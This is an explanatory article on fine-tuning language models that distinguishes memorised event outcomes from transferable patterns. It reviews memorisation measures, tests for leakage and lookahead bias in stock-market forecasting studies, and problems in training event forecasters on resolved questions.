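# Fine-tuning language models on domain data: memorising specific events versus learning patterns that transfer

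## Fine-tuning, memorisation and distribution shift: the terms and the tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its developers first train it on a very large, general collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as hospital notes, company announcements or solved mathematics problems. This adjusts the numerical weights set during pretraining, making some continuations more probable and others less.

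After such training, a model can do better in its field for two different reasons. It may have memorised how particular episodes ended, where an episode is one event in the data, such as one patient's admission or one company's earnings report. Or it may have learned a transferable pattern, a relation between input and answer that also holds for episodes absent from the training data. Both produce the right answer on familiar material, so experiments have to change the inputs in a controlled way to distinguish them.

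### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, as Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, and the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one at 0.01 adds 4.61. The prompt's own tokens usually stay out of the sum, which *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) justifies on the ground that the model should learn to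 produce the response and not to reconstruct the input.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same loss in terms of a target distribution, which at each position gives probability 1 to the token in the example and 0 to every other token. If an example describes a company whose shares fall after it announces good news, the target gives "fall" probability 1, however unusual that outcome was. The loss drops by the same amount whether the model predicts "fall" from a rule or from a stored association with that company and date, and each further epoch (a complete pass through the training data) pushes the model towards "fall" again.

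Continued pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in plain documents from a field, before any question-and-answer training, and every token counts towards the loss. Woodward and colleagues cite the mathematics model Llemma as a case where this method produced strong reasoning. Documents from a field tend to include both the first report of an event and later accounts of what followed, so a model can learn the outcome even if nobody wrote it as a training answer.

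Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries at rank 8. The *LoRA* paper reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters, a large capacity compared with the hundred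 bits needed to record a hundred rise-or-fall outcomes.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a checking function supplies the score, for example by comparing an answer with the known result of a sum, the method is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). In the version that Woodward and colleagues used, the model writes $K$ answers to one prompt, and the checking function gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get a weight of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, the model does not change. The part of the loss for right answers has the same form as the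 SFT loss, with the model's own correct answers in place of the examples.

This difference in where the answers come from may affect memorisation. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in an answer, while RL supplies about one bit per answer (right or wrong). RL therefore gives the model much less information from which to memorise the details of an event. But this offers little protection when the answer is itself a single bit, such as whether a share price rose.

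### Three things called memorisation

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reports that no definition of memorisation in language models is universally accepted. The forms it surveys range from exact strings to facts restated in other words. Three meanings matter for fine-tuning on domain data.

Verbatim memorisation is the narrowest of these terms. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a training passage into a prefix $p$ of $k$ tokens and a suffix $s$. The suffix is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model, prompted with $p$ and choosing the most probable token at each step, produces $s$ exactly. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In their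 main test, which used 50-token suffixes, extraction rose with model size, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prefix. On a sample deliberately rich in repeated passages, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

Exact reproduction does not prove storage, though, because a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having stored that string (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how much predictability contributes, using Wikipedia passages from before and after the training cutoff of the model OLMo 2 32B (the date its training data end). With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84%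 of the passages it could not have seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

A forecast may be only one word long, and the 50-token test does not apply to an answer that short. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any document that contains it. In forecasting and diagnosis, this takes the form of outcome recall, in which the model answers from stored knowledge of how the episode ended instead of from the evidence in the input. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives the example of Kodak, which on 28 July 2020 announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. Its shares rose by roughly 318% the next day. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the company's name, its ticker and the date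 29 July 2020, but no news, and asked whether the price had gone up or down, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

Across many companies, the probability that the model would commit to either direction fell almost to zero for dates after its training cutoff. A model that commits to a direction can still be wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) identifies confident but wrong recall, more than absent recall, as the main cause of disagreement between model forecasts and markets. Recalling outcomes can therefore make a forecast worse, as well as making it look better than it is.

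Counterfactual memorisation asks what one training example contributed. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for an example $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ measures performance on $x$. The value is the expected performance on $x$ of models trained with $x$, minus that of models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. News reports of specific events tended to score in the middle to high range. Automatically generated notices about stock options scored around 0.04, because the data contained many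 near-copies and a model trained without one notice was still trained on others like it.

Copies thus raise verbatim extraction but lower the counterfactual score. Ghosh and colleagues found this conflict between the measures when they trained Mistral 7B on strings from an artificial grammar. Under a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent of three strings counted as memorised first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. The counterfactual measure reversed the order. They also propose a stricter version, contextual memorisation, which begins only when the loss on a string falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without that string reaches on it. Until then, the extra exposure may only have taught the general pattern sooner. A claim that a method "reduces memorisation" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these measures fell.

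### When memorising is the right thing to do

Some facts, such as a company's telephone number, follow from no rule, so a model has to store them to reproduce them. The less obvious case is the rare example that looks like noise.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. In a sample of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If the label of such an example cannot be inferred from the rest of the data, a learner must either memorise it or get it wrong. Memorising the label helps when the subpopulation has a frequency of around $1/n$, because other members are likely to turn up later. It barely helps when the example is an outlier. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases from a single example, so the best policy is to memorise both.

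Feldman shows that a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus $\tau_1$ times the expected number of once-seen training examples it gets wrong, where $\tau_1$ depends only on the number of training examples, $n$, and the spread of frequencies. In Feldman's example, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 items, and the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the samples then appear once, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these samples ends up about 7 percentage points above it. The reasoning extends to some wrong labels, as long as the observed label is still the most likely one. Storing a wrong label can do harm when the example has many correctly labelled neighbours.

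The theorem concerns classification, and a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, questions how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. Ghosh and colleagues did find something similar in text generation, where their models usually performed best on unseen strings only after memorising some of the training strings. The argument is also limited to cases that resemble later ones, since memorising a case helps only if similar cases appear later. Other patients with a rare syndrome may well appear after the first, but the date 29 July 2020 will not recur.

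### Kinds of shift and kinds of edit

An in-distribution test uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test data, and researchers call test data that differs in this way out-of-distribution. Five kinds of shift matter here.

- A later period. Events after the training cutoff cannot be in memory, though the world may also have changed by then.
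- Another site, such as a second hospital with different patients and different habits of record-keeping.
- New wording for the same content.
- A changed rule. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) compares shallow memorisation to that of an economics student whose game theory fails once the payoffs differ.
- A new subject, as when training is on mathematics and the test is on physics.

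Any of these tests can fail through leakage, where information about the correct answer reaches the model through its training data or its input. Woodward and colleagues checked for this by comparing public and private tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic problems in quantum field theory, then tested it on problems adapted from public textbooks and papers and on TPBench, a private, human-written set. RL raised scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on the public sets and by 5.7 on the private one. If leaked solutions had driven the improvement, the public sets should have gained more. SFT raised scores by 1.3 and 0.4 points on the public sets and by 3.3 on the private one. Another check is to compare models with different training cutoffs, as *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) does with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, because only the newer model could have memorised events from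 the period between the two cutoffs.

Testers can go further than waiting for new data by using counterfactual inputs, which are altered so that they no longer match what really happened or what is usually true. Reasoning tests with altered rules use the same method. (Counterfactual memorisation is a separate term that involves altering the training set.) Turning a profit into a loss, or a positive biopsy into a negative one, should change the model's answer. Renaming the patient, moving the company to another city, or masking names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders should not.

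The two kinds of test catch different failures. A model that relies on recalling outcomes will keep giving the historical answer after the decisive fact has changed, and may stop giving it when only the name has changed. Both kinds are needed, because a model that ignores its input passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, and one that changes its answer after any edit passes every test in which it should change.

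### An invented example

All the companies and numbers here are invented. A developer fine-tunes a model on 100 announcements in which a company raises or cuts its profit forecast, each paired with the direction of the share price the next day. Rises and falls are equally common. The rule "raised forecast, rise; cut forecast, fall" fits 80 of the 100, and it holds just as often for other announcements, then and later. For the reversed test the developer swaps "raises" and "cuts" in the 100 seen announcements and counts an answer as correct if it fits the edited text under the rule. Four models would then score as follows, in per cent:

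| What the model does | Seen | Unseen, same period | Later | Seen, facts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the 100 outcomes, guesses elsewhere | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Applies the rule and recalls nothing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Recalls 60 of the outcomes, applies the rule elsewhere | 92 | 80 | 80 | 52 |
| Recalls the whole period's news from pretraining, guesses elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 50 | 20 |

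The score on seen announcements is misleading because it ranks the model that learned only the rule last. Testing on unseen announcements from the same period reveals memorisation in the first model but not in the fourth, which had already been trained on the press coverage before fine-tuning. Testing on later announcements reveals it in both. With real data, scores on later announcements could also drop because the rule itself had weakened.

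The two unseen sets don't distinguish the second model from the third, because both have learned the rule. Only the reversed announcements show that the third model doesn't apply the rule when it has memorised the outcome. For the 60 announcements whose outcomes it memorised, it predicts the original price move, which is correct for the edited text only in the 12 cases where the price had originally moved against the rule. It gets the other 40 right by applying the rule, for a total of 52 correct answers.

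The developer can compute a counterfactual memorisation value for one of the 20 exceptions, a company whose shares fell after it raised its forecast, by training ten models, each on a random 50 of the 100 announcements. Five of the samples include this announcement. The models trained on those samples give "fall" probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, averaging 0.90. The other five models follow the rule and give probabilities of 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15, averaging 0.20. The value is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, above the 0.5 that Feldman suggests as a possible threshold. For an announcement that follows the rule, the probability of the correct outcome might average 0.93 in models trained on it and 0.81 in the others, a value of 0.12.

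Feldman also shows that the average of these values over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on seen and unseen examples. In the table, that gap is 50 points for the first model and 12 for the third. It is zero for the fourth, even though that model recalls every outcome, because its pretraining data still contains news reports of an announcement after the announcement is removed from the fine-tuning set.

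## Fine-tuning on stock-market history

Every share-price move has a date and a recorded outcome, and the press may write about a large one for years, so a model trained on market history can easily learn what happened without learning why. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, concluded that two models they fine-tuned on news and prices did this. The accuracy figures are consistent with that conclusion, but also with other explanations.

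### Training and testing on the same months

Li and colleagues used LoRA at rank 64 to fine-tune two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data came from FNSPID, a collection of financial news and share prices, and covered the 30 companies of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from January 2020 to December 2022. The main test used market data for the same companies from January to June 2022.

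| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change on "unseen" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.61% | 72.16% | −21.53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.73% | 76.52% | −18.06% |

The six test months fall within the three training years, so recall alone could explain the 20-point gain. The models may also have learned a rule, but the gain doesn't let us distinguish this from recall. Llama 3.1's pretraining data run to December 2023, according to Benhenda's *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), but before fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version scored close to chance on events from early 2022. It apparently got little usable memory of these price moves from pretraining and the rest from fine-tuning.

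Li and colleagues add two scores of their own. The first should rise when a model favours the stocks it saw most often:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{S}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s\,q_s - 1\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of stocks, $w_s$ is the share of the training data that concerns stock $s$, and $q_s$ is the model's prediction score for it. The reported bias is 0.2895 for Qwen and 0.3122 for Llama. If the prediction scores are probabilities, the printed formula cannot give these values, because the sum would be a weighted average no greater than 1 and the whole expression could not exceed zero. With 30 stocks, a bias of 0.2895 requires an average prediction score of about 9.7. Either the scores use another scale or the calculation used a different formula. Even a correct version would measure a preference for certain companies, not memory of what happened to them on a given day.

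The second score compares the model's predictions with history:

$$\text{Memory} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\left(\mathbf{p}^{\text{model}}_t, \mathbf{p}^{\text{hist}}_t\right)$$

At each of $T$ points in time, the metric takes the cosine of the angle between a vector of predictions and a vector describing the historical pattern. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Qwen scored 0.7759 and Llama 0.8113. A skilled forecaster's predictions would also agree with history, so a high value does not distinguish memorisation from forecasting skill. The value also depends on how the vectors encode a fall, which Li and colleagues do not specify. Suppose a model answers "rise" for all 30 stocks on a day when 15 rose. The cosine is 0.71 if a fall is encoded as 0, but 0 if a fall is encoded as −1.

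### What the unseen data could have been

The claim that the models memorised *instead of* learning rests on the last column of the table, which gives the change in accuracy on unseen data as a share of the accuracy before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues do not describe the unseen data or say which companies and dates they cover. They also do not report the accuracy before fine-tuning.

The starting accuracy matters because a model that has only memorised old outcomes should still score about 50% on new questions with two equally common answers. If Qwen began at the 51.61% it scored on the other test, a relative fall of 21.53% left it at 40.5%. On the same assumption, Llama fell from 54.73% to 44.8%. To finish at 50%, Qwen would have had to start at 63.7% and Llama at 61.0%, which would be remarkable for untuned models of this size forecasting share prices.

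A score well below 50% means that the model is systematically wrong. It could have learned a relation that held from 2020 to 2022 and later reversed, or a general tendency to predict "fall" that failed in a rising market. In both cases the model learned a pattern that stopped working. If the unseen data came from after 2022, changed market conditions could explain the whole decline.

If they came from other companies in the same three years, that explanation is much weaker, but the data would not be fully unseen. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) distinguishes direct exposure to later information about the target market from indirect exposure through related markets, other securities or common economic conditions. A model trained on 30 large companies in March 2020 has indirect exposure to the rest of the market in that month. A fall in accuracy despite this advantage would be stronger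 evidence that fine-tuning was harmful.

Fine-tuning another model on the same news, with the outcomes shuffled among the companies, would have helped. That model could only memorise, so its accuracy on the unseen data would have given a baseline for memorisation alone.

### When an unchanged prediction is correct

*Profit Mirage* also reports a test with counterfactual inputs and no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues took five published trading systems that used GPT-4o and altered the information they received about ten large US companies between January 2022 and June 2023. They changed or removed news, replaced price series with averages or random walks, and altered indicators such as price-to-earnings ratios. The share of predictions that stayed the same ranged from 69% for TradingAgents to 82% for FinMem. Li and colleagues take this as proof that the systems mainly recite memorised patterns.

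Each worked example changes one kind of evidence and keeps the rest. For Nvidia's results of 25 May 2022, the edit cuts revenue from $8.29 billion to $7.64 billion and makes the outlook cautious, while prices and technical indicators stay the same. For Tesla on 19 October 2022, the edit reverses the price trend of the previous five days and leaves the earnings news unchanged.

Keeping the same prediction can be the correct response to such an edit. A system that predicted a fall for Nvidia on the true figures should still predict a fall on worse ones. A system that ignores the reversed Tesla trend may also be right, because five days of prices carry little information about the next move and the earnings news has not changed. Both count as failures under this measure, because it doesn't use a correct answer for the edited case. A strategy that changed its answer after every edit, whether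 or not the change made sense, would score best. Li and colleagues' own system, FactFin, selects trading strategies partly by how much their answers change after edits, and it kept only 24% to 34% of its predictions.

Predictions can also be stable because a model habitually gives the same answer. If a system choosing between buy, sell and hold outputs "buy" 80% of the time regardless of the input, and splits the rest equally between the other two, two independent answers agree 66% of the time. At 90% "buy", they agree 82% of the time. The observed range is 69% to 82%, and the companies included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which a model might well favour because of their reputation. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this kind of standing belief a brand prior and distinguish it from memory of a dated outcome. They ask a model about the same company on twelve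 different dates. Confidence that hardly varies suggests a brand prior, while jumps on particular dates suggest recall.

A comparison with events after October 2023, GPT-4o's training cutoff, would have distinguished between these possibilities. If the systems had ignored edits just as often for those events, recall could not have been the reason.

In a later run of the same test, Li and colleagues found that InvestLM, a model fine-tuned on financial text, kept 88% of its predictions on average across six assets. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which they think leads a model to memorise specific events instead of learning general patterns. But they did not test InvestLM's base model, and the trading systems they compared it with ran on GPT-4o, so the difference may come from the underlying models. FinGPT, which they also class as fine-tuned, changed its predictions more often than FinMem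 did on Apple, Tencent and Bitcoin.

### What models recall about markets

Direct questions give much clearer evidence of recall. Benhenda reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in 2025 that GPT-4o could give S&P 500 closing values with an error below 1% for dates inside its training window, and that the errors grew sharply for later dates. Neither telling the model to respect a historical boundary nor masking prevented this recall, according to the summary by Gao and colleagues. In *Profit Mirage*, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 averaged between 85% and 93% on four kinds of question about 2022 and early 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022.

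Lopez-Lira and colleagues also concluded that if a model may have memorised an outcome, a correct answer is equally consistent with skill and with no skill. Historical tests inside the training window therefore cannot measure the model's ability to forecast. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) restate this argument in *MemGuard-Alpha*. Anyone who trains forecasters on questions that have already resolved faces the same problem.

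A tester also cannot rely on the model to report what it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,226 dated facts about US prices, interest rates and Federal Reserve decisions. They measured knowledge on 1,340 of them. These were the numerical facts that a model would get wrong by repeating last month's value, and all the Federal Reserve decisions, weighted so that always answering "unchanged" would score only a third. GPT-5 scored 76% on these, against a chance level of about 27%, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as of an earlier date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

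### A regression test for recall

Gao and colleagues look for recall in forecasts that the model makes from real news. They start from a simple account of how memory could enter a forecast. The outcome is $Y = \mu(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\mu(X)$ is what the news $X$ justifies expecting and $\varepsilon$ is the surprise that nobody could have known. A contaminated forecast is

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu(X) + \gamma L \varepsilon$$

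where $L$ is how strongly the model remembers the outcome and $\gamma$ is how much of that memory reaches the forecast. The error is then $(\gamma L - 1)\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the expected squared error is a quarter of an honest forecaster's, although the model reads the news no better.

To measure $L$, they use the query from the Kodak example (a company and a date, but no news) and add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a recall probability. They then fit a regression on 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023:

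$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varphi\,\text{signal}_{i,t} + \eta\,\text{recall}_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(\text{signal}_{i,t} \times \text{recall}_{i,t+1}) + u_{i,t+1}$$

Here $r_{i,t+1}$ is company $i$'s next-day return in per cent, and the signal is +1, 0 or −1 for headlines that Llama 3.3 70B rated good, neutral or bad. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ absorb the average return of each company and each date, and $u$ is the remaining error. The coefficient of interest is $\delta$. A signal based only on the news should predict returns equally well whether or not the model remembers the day, but one that also draws on memory should predict them better where recall is strong.

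The estimate of $\delta$ was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64 (the estimate divided by its standard error; values above about 2 are conventionally significant). A one-step increase in the signal was associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher where recall was zero and 0.303 points higher where recall was complete. A second application, which used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending two quarters later, also gave a positive $\delta$, with a t-statistic of 2.01.

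One weakness of the test is that $\delta$ could be positive even if the model used no memory. Events that move prices more also receive more coverage, which makes them easier to memorise. Average recall peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile. Headlines could have had a larger effect on prices on those days, which would also make $\delta$ positive. The date terms remove each day's average return, but they do not remove a stronger response to news.

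Gao and colleagues ran a placebo test on 2024, after the model's training cutoff, and $\delta$ was no longer significant. But recall that year was so close to zero, with a standard deviation of around one millionth, that the test could hardly have detected an interaction. A regression that used only the direction of the model's recall, without the headline, gives better support. It predicted returns in the half of the sample with higher recall (t = 3.59) but not in the other half (t = −0.33), so the model's recall does contain real information about outcomes.

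A model's claims of knowledge may be an uneven guide to what it can recall. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on their monthly facts dropped to chance for months after mid-2021, although its claims of knowledge extended to early 2023. On share prices, the tested models could recall considerably more than they claimed. A model can therefore answer "unknown" when it does recall a price movement, or confidently give a direction when it doesn't.

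Another approach is membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. Roy and colleagues applied five such methods to seven models. At first the scores seemed to identify which models had trained on data from a given date, with values of up to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. After they adjusted for each model's usual range of scores, the values fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, because the original scores had mostly reflected differences between the models. Roy and colleagues withdrew the trading results reported in an earlier version of their paper.

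### Why a decline after the cutoff is ambiguous

The more common check compares a model's performance before and after its training cutoff. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that market conditions also differ between the two periods, so a decline alone cannot show memorisation. Of the 16 trading studies they could assess on this point, none documented whether every model could have seen data from every test period in training, and 11 reported nothing about it.

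Some researchers try to remove the problem by choosing two periods with similar market returns. In *Profit Mirage*, the market rose 13.79% in the middle of 2021 and 13.35% in the second half of 2024, while the total returns of the five GPT-4o systems were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Benhenda made a similar comparison with five technology stocks and included strategies that have no memory of outcomes. The figures show how each strategy's return compared with simply holding the five stocks, in percentage points:

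| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Random positions | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
| Buying recent winners | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
| Following moving averages | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |

Random positions did 10 points worse in the second period than in the first, although the five stocks gained almost the same amount in both. The language models' results fell by more than that, and their large advantage in 2021 suggests recall. But with only five stocks and one pair of half-years, a change of 15 points is not far outside what strategies without memory produced.

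Changes in the market can also hide a model's recall. In Gao and colleagues' data, a one-step increase in the headline signal went with a return 0.436 percentage points higher in 2024, after the cutoff, compared with 0.21 points higher from 2012 to 2023, before it. Comparing only those two numbers would have revealed no sign of a problem, even though the regression indicated contamination in the earlier period.

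Models trained only on text from before each forecast avoid the comparison. *DatedGPT* (2026) tested such a model, with 4 billion parameters, on 61,290 company-days of headlines from 2014 to 2024. Its signal was associated with 29.6 basis points of next-day return per standard deviation (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The conventionally trained Llama 2 7B reached 35.3 and Gemma 3 4B reached 26.9. A language model can therefore extract useful information from headlines without training on later text, and the advantage of including that text looks modest in this task.

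### A sealed test of a fine-tuned model

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, avoided the main flaw of *Profit Mirage* by keeping training, validation and test periods separate. They fine-tuned Laya, an open model that returns probabilities for set questions instead of writing text, on news about S&P 500 companies from July 2024 to June 2025. They trained it for one epoch, using each company's actual price move over the following five days as the main label. The two validation periods were the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and the test covered January to July 2026. The test months had already passed, but a software lock hid the outcomes from the researchers until they had fixed their hypotheses and analysis code.

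They also masked the news by replacing company names, tickers, people, dates and all mentions of price moves with placeholders or vague wording, but they kept revenue, earnings and forecasts.

The main measure was the daily information coefficient. Each day, it compares the model's ranking of the companies in the news with the ranking of their actual price moves, after removing the effects of the market and the sector:

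$$\overline{\text{IC}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_S(\hat{N}_t, z_t)$$

Here $\hat{N}_t$ holds the predictions on day $t$, $z_t$ holds the moves, and $\rho_S$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a model ranks five companies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their moves rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation for that day is 0.8. Real correlations are far smaller. If predictions and moves are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.065 means that the model ranks about 52 of every 100 pairs of companies in the right order.

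The fine-tuned model, Laya-Fin, scored 0.055 in the first validation quarter and 0.065 in the second. On the sealed test it scored 0.020, or fewer than 51 pairs in 100, with a t-statistic of 1.67. Other models also fell:

| Model | October–December 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin (fine-tuned) | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Laya (not fine-tuned) | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| d1-ultra (commercial) | 0.097 | 0.039 |
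| span-02 (commercial) | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| drex-v2.0 (commercial) | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| Language model with an April 2024 cutoff | 0.052 | 0.001 |

Memorised training episodes cannot explain Laya-Fin's good validation scores, because both validation quarters came after the training year. The model could in principle have memorised outcomes during pretraining, since Laya's developers released it in September 2026, after the whole sample had ended, and have not disclosed its training data. But that would explain the fall in scores only if the model had memorised 2025 better than 2026. The last row of the table is evidence against this. It shows a model whose training data ended in April 2024, before either period, and whose score also fell almost to zero, though Dehkordi and colleagues ran it on a sample of only 2,000 events.

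Selection probably explains part of Laya-Fin's fall. Dehkordi and colleagues made it their main model because it had the highest score among the eligible candidates in the second validation quarter, and the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. The same effect appeared when they searched for conditions in which a signal worked especially well after the market opened. They examined 75 combinations of model and condition, and eight passed a strict rule on both validation quarters. On the test, five of the eight changed sign and the other three were small.

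But selection cannot explain all the falls in the table. Dehkordi and colleagues picked the three commercial models on the first validation quarter, and the models' scores still fell by 41% to 60% from the second quarter to the test. Chance also plays a part, since Laya-Fin's fall of 0.045 is only about twice its standard error if the two periods are treated as independent.

A decline shared by models with such different training histories points mainly to a change in the market or in the mix of news. In an analysis run after opening the test data, Dehkordi and colleagues traced the decline to events without a scheduled earnings report. On days when a company had a scheduled report, Laya-Fin's coefficient was 0.125 and 0.106 in the validation quarters and 0.134 on the test. On the other test events, more than 90% of the total, it was 0.013. Only the model's reading of earnings news therefore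 transferred to a new year. It is unknown whether fine-tuning created that ability, because the control model for this question gave nearly constant answers.

Masking often failed to hide a company's identity from the commercial models. Dehkordi and colleagues showed each model 400 masked news summaries, each with four candidate companies of similar size from the same sector. Guessing from the amount of news each candidate usually receives would be right 28% of the time. The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, and Laya without fine-tuning did so in 32%. Details such as a drug approval or the number of stores can identify a company without its name. These clues remain unless the events themselves are replaced, as in training methods that turn them into symbols.

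A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. When Dehkordi and colleagues restored the names, d1-ultra's coefficient rose only from 0.026 to 0.029. To test for memory directly, they have registered a further study on news published from 22 October 2026, after the release of every model involved. They will check whether the commercial models' scores fall by more than those of baselines that cannot have seen the test period, a comparison that should in principle subtract the effect of market change. But those baselines already scored close to zero on the 2026 test, so they have almost no room to fall. If news becomes harder to interpret in the new period, the commercial models' scores will fall by more even if the models never remembered any outcomes.

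## Training forecasters on events that have already happened

Share prices can be checked every day, but an election or a peace agreement can take months or years to resolve. Developers need questions with known answers to train a language model to forecast such events, so they have to use events that are already over. The model may then recall how those events ended. In an example from *Hindcast* (2026), a model asked today who will win the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina with near certainty.

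Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that questions about events before a model's training cutoff are useless for training as well as for testing. A model that can earn its reward by recalling the answer gets no practice in finding evidence or reasoning from it. Using only events after the cutoff avoids this problem but leaves far less data, all from one short period. A model trained only on an economic boom may learn patterns that fail in a recession.

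### How one training question reveals the answer to another

Even when all the training events happened after the model's cutoff, learning the outcome of one can reveal the outcome of another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?". Once the model has learned who won the election, it can infer that the same person won their party's primary, without forecasting anything. Training still rewards that answer, which reinforces whatever reasoning the model wrote.

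Putting the questions in date order fixes this example but creates another problem. When the model reaches a question, its weights contain the outcomes of all the earlier ones. It is therefore trained to predict the next few days or weeks from almost complete knowledge of the past, and never to predict a year ahead. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalises memorising what happened, but they do not propose one.

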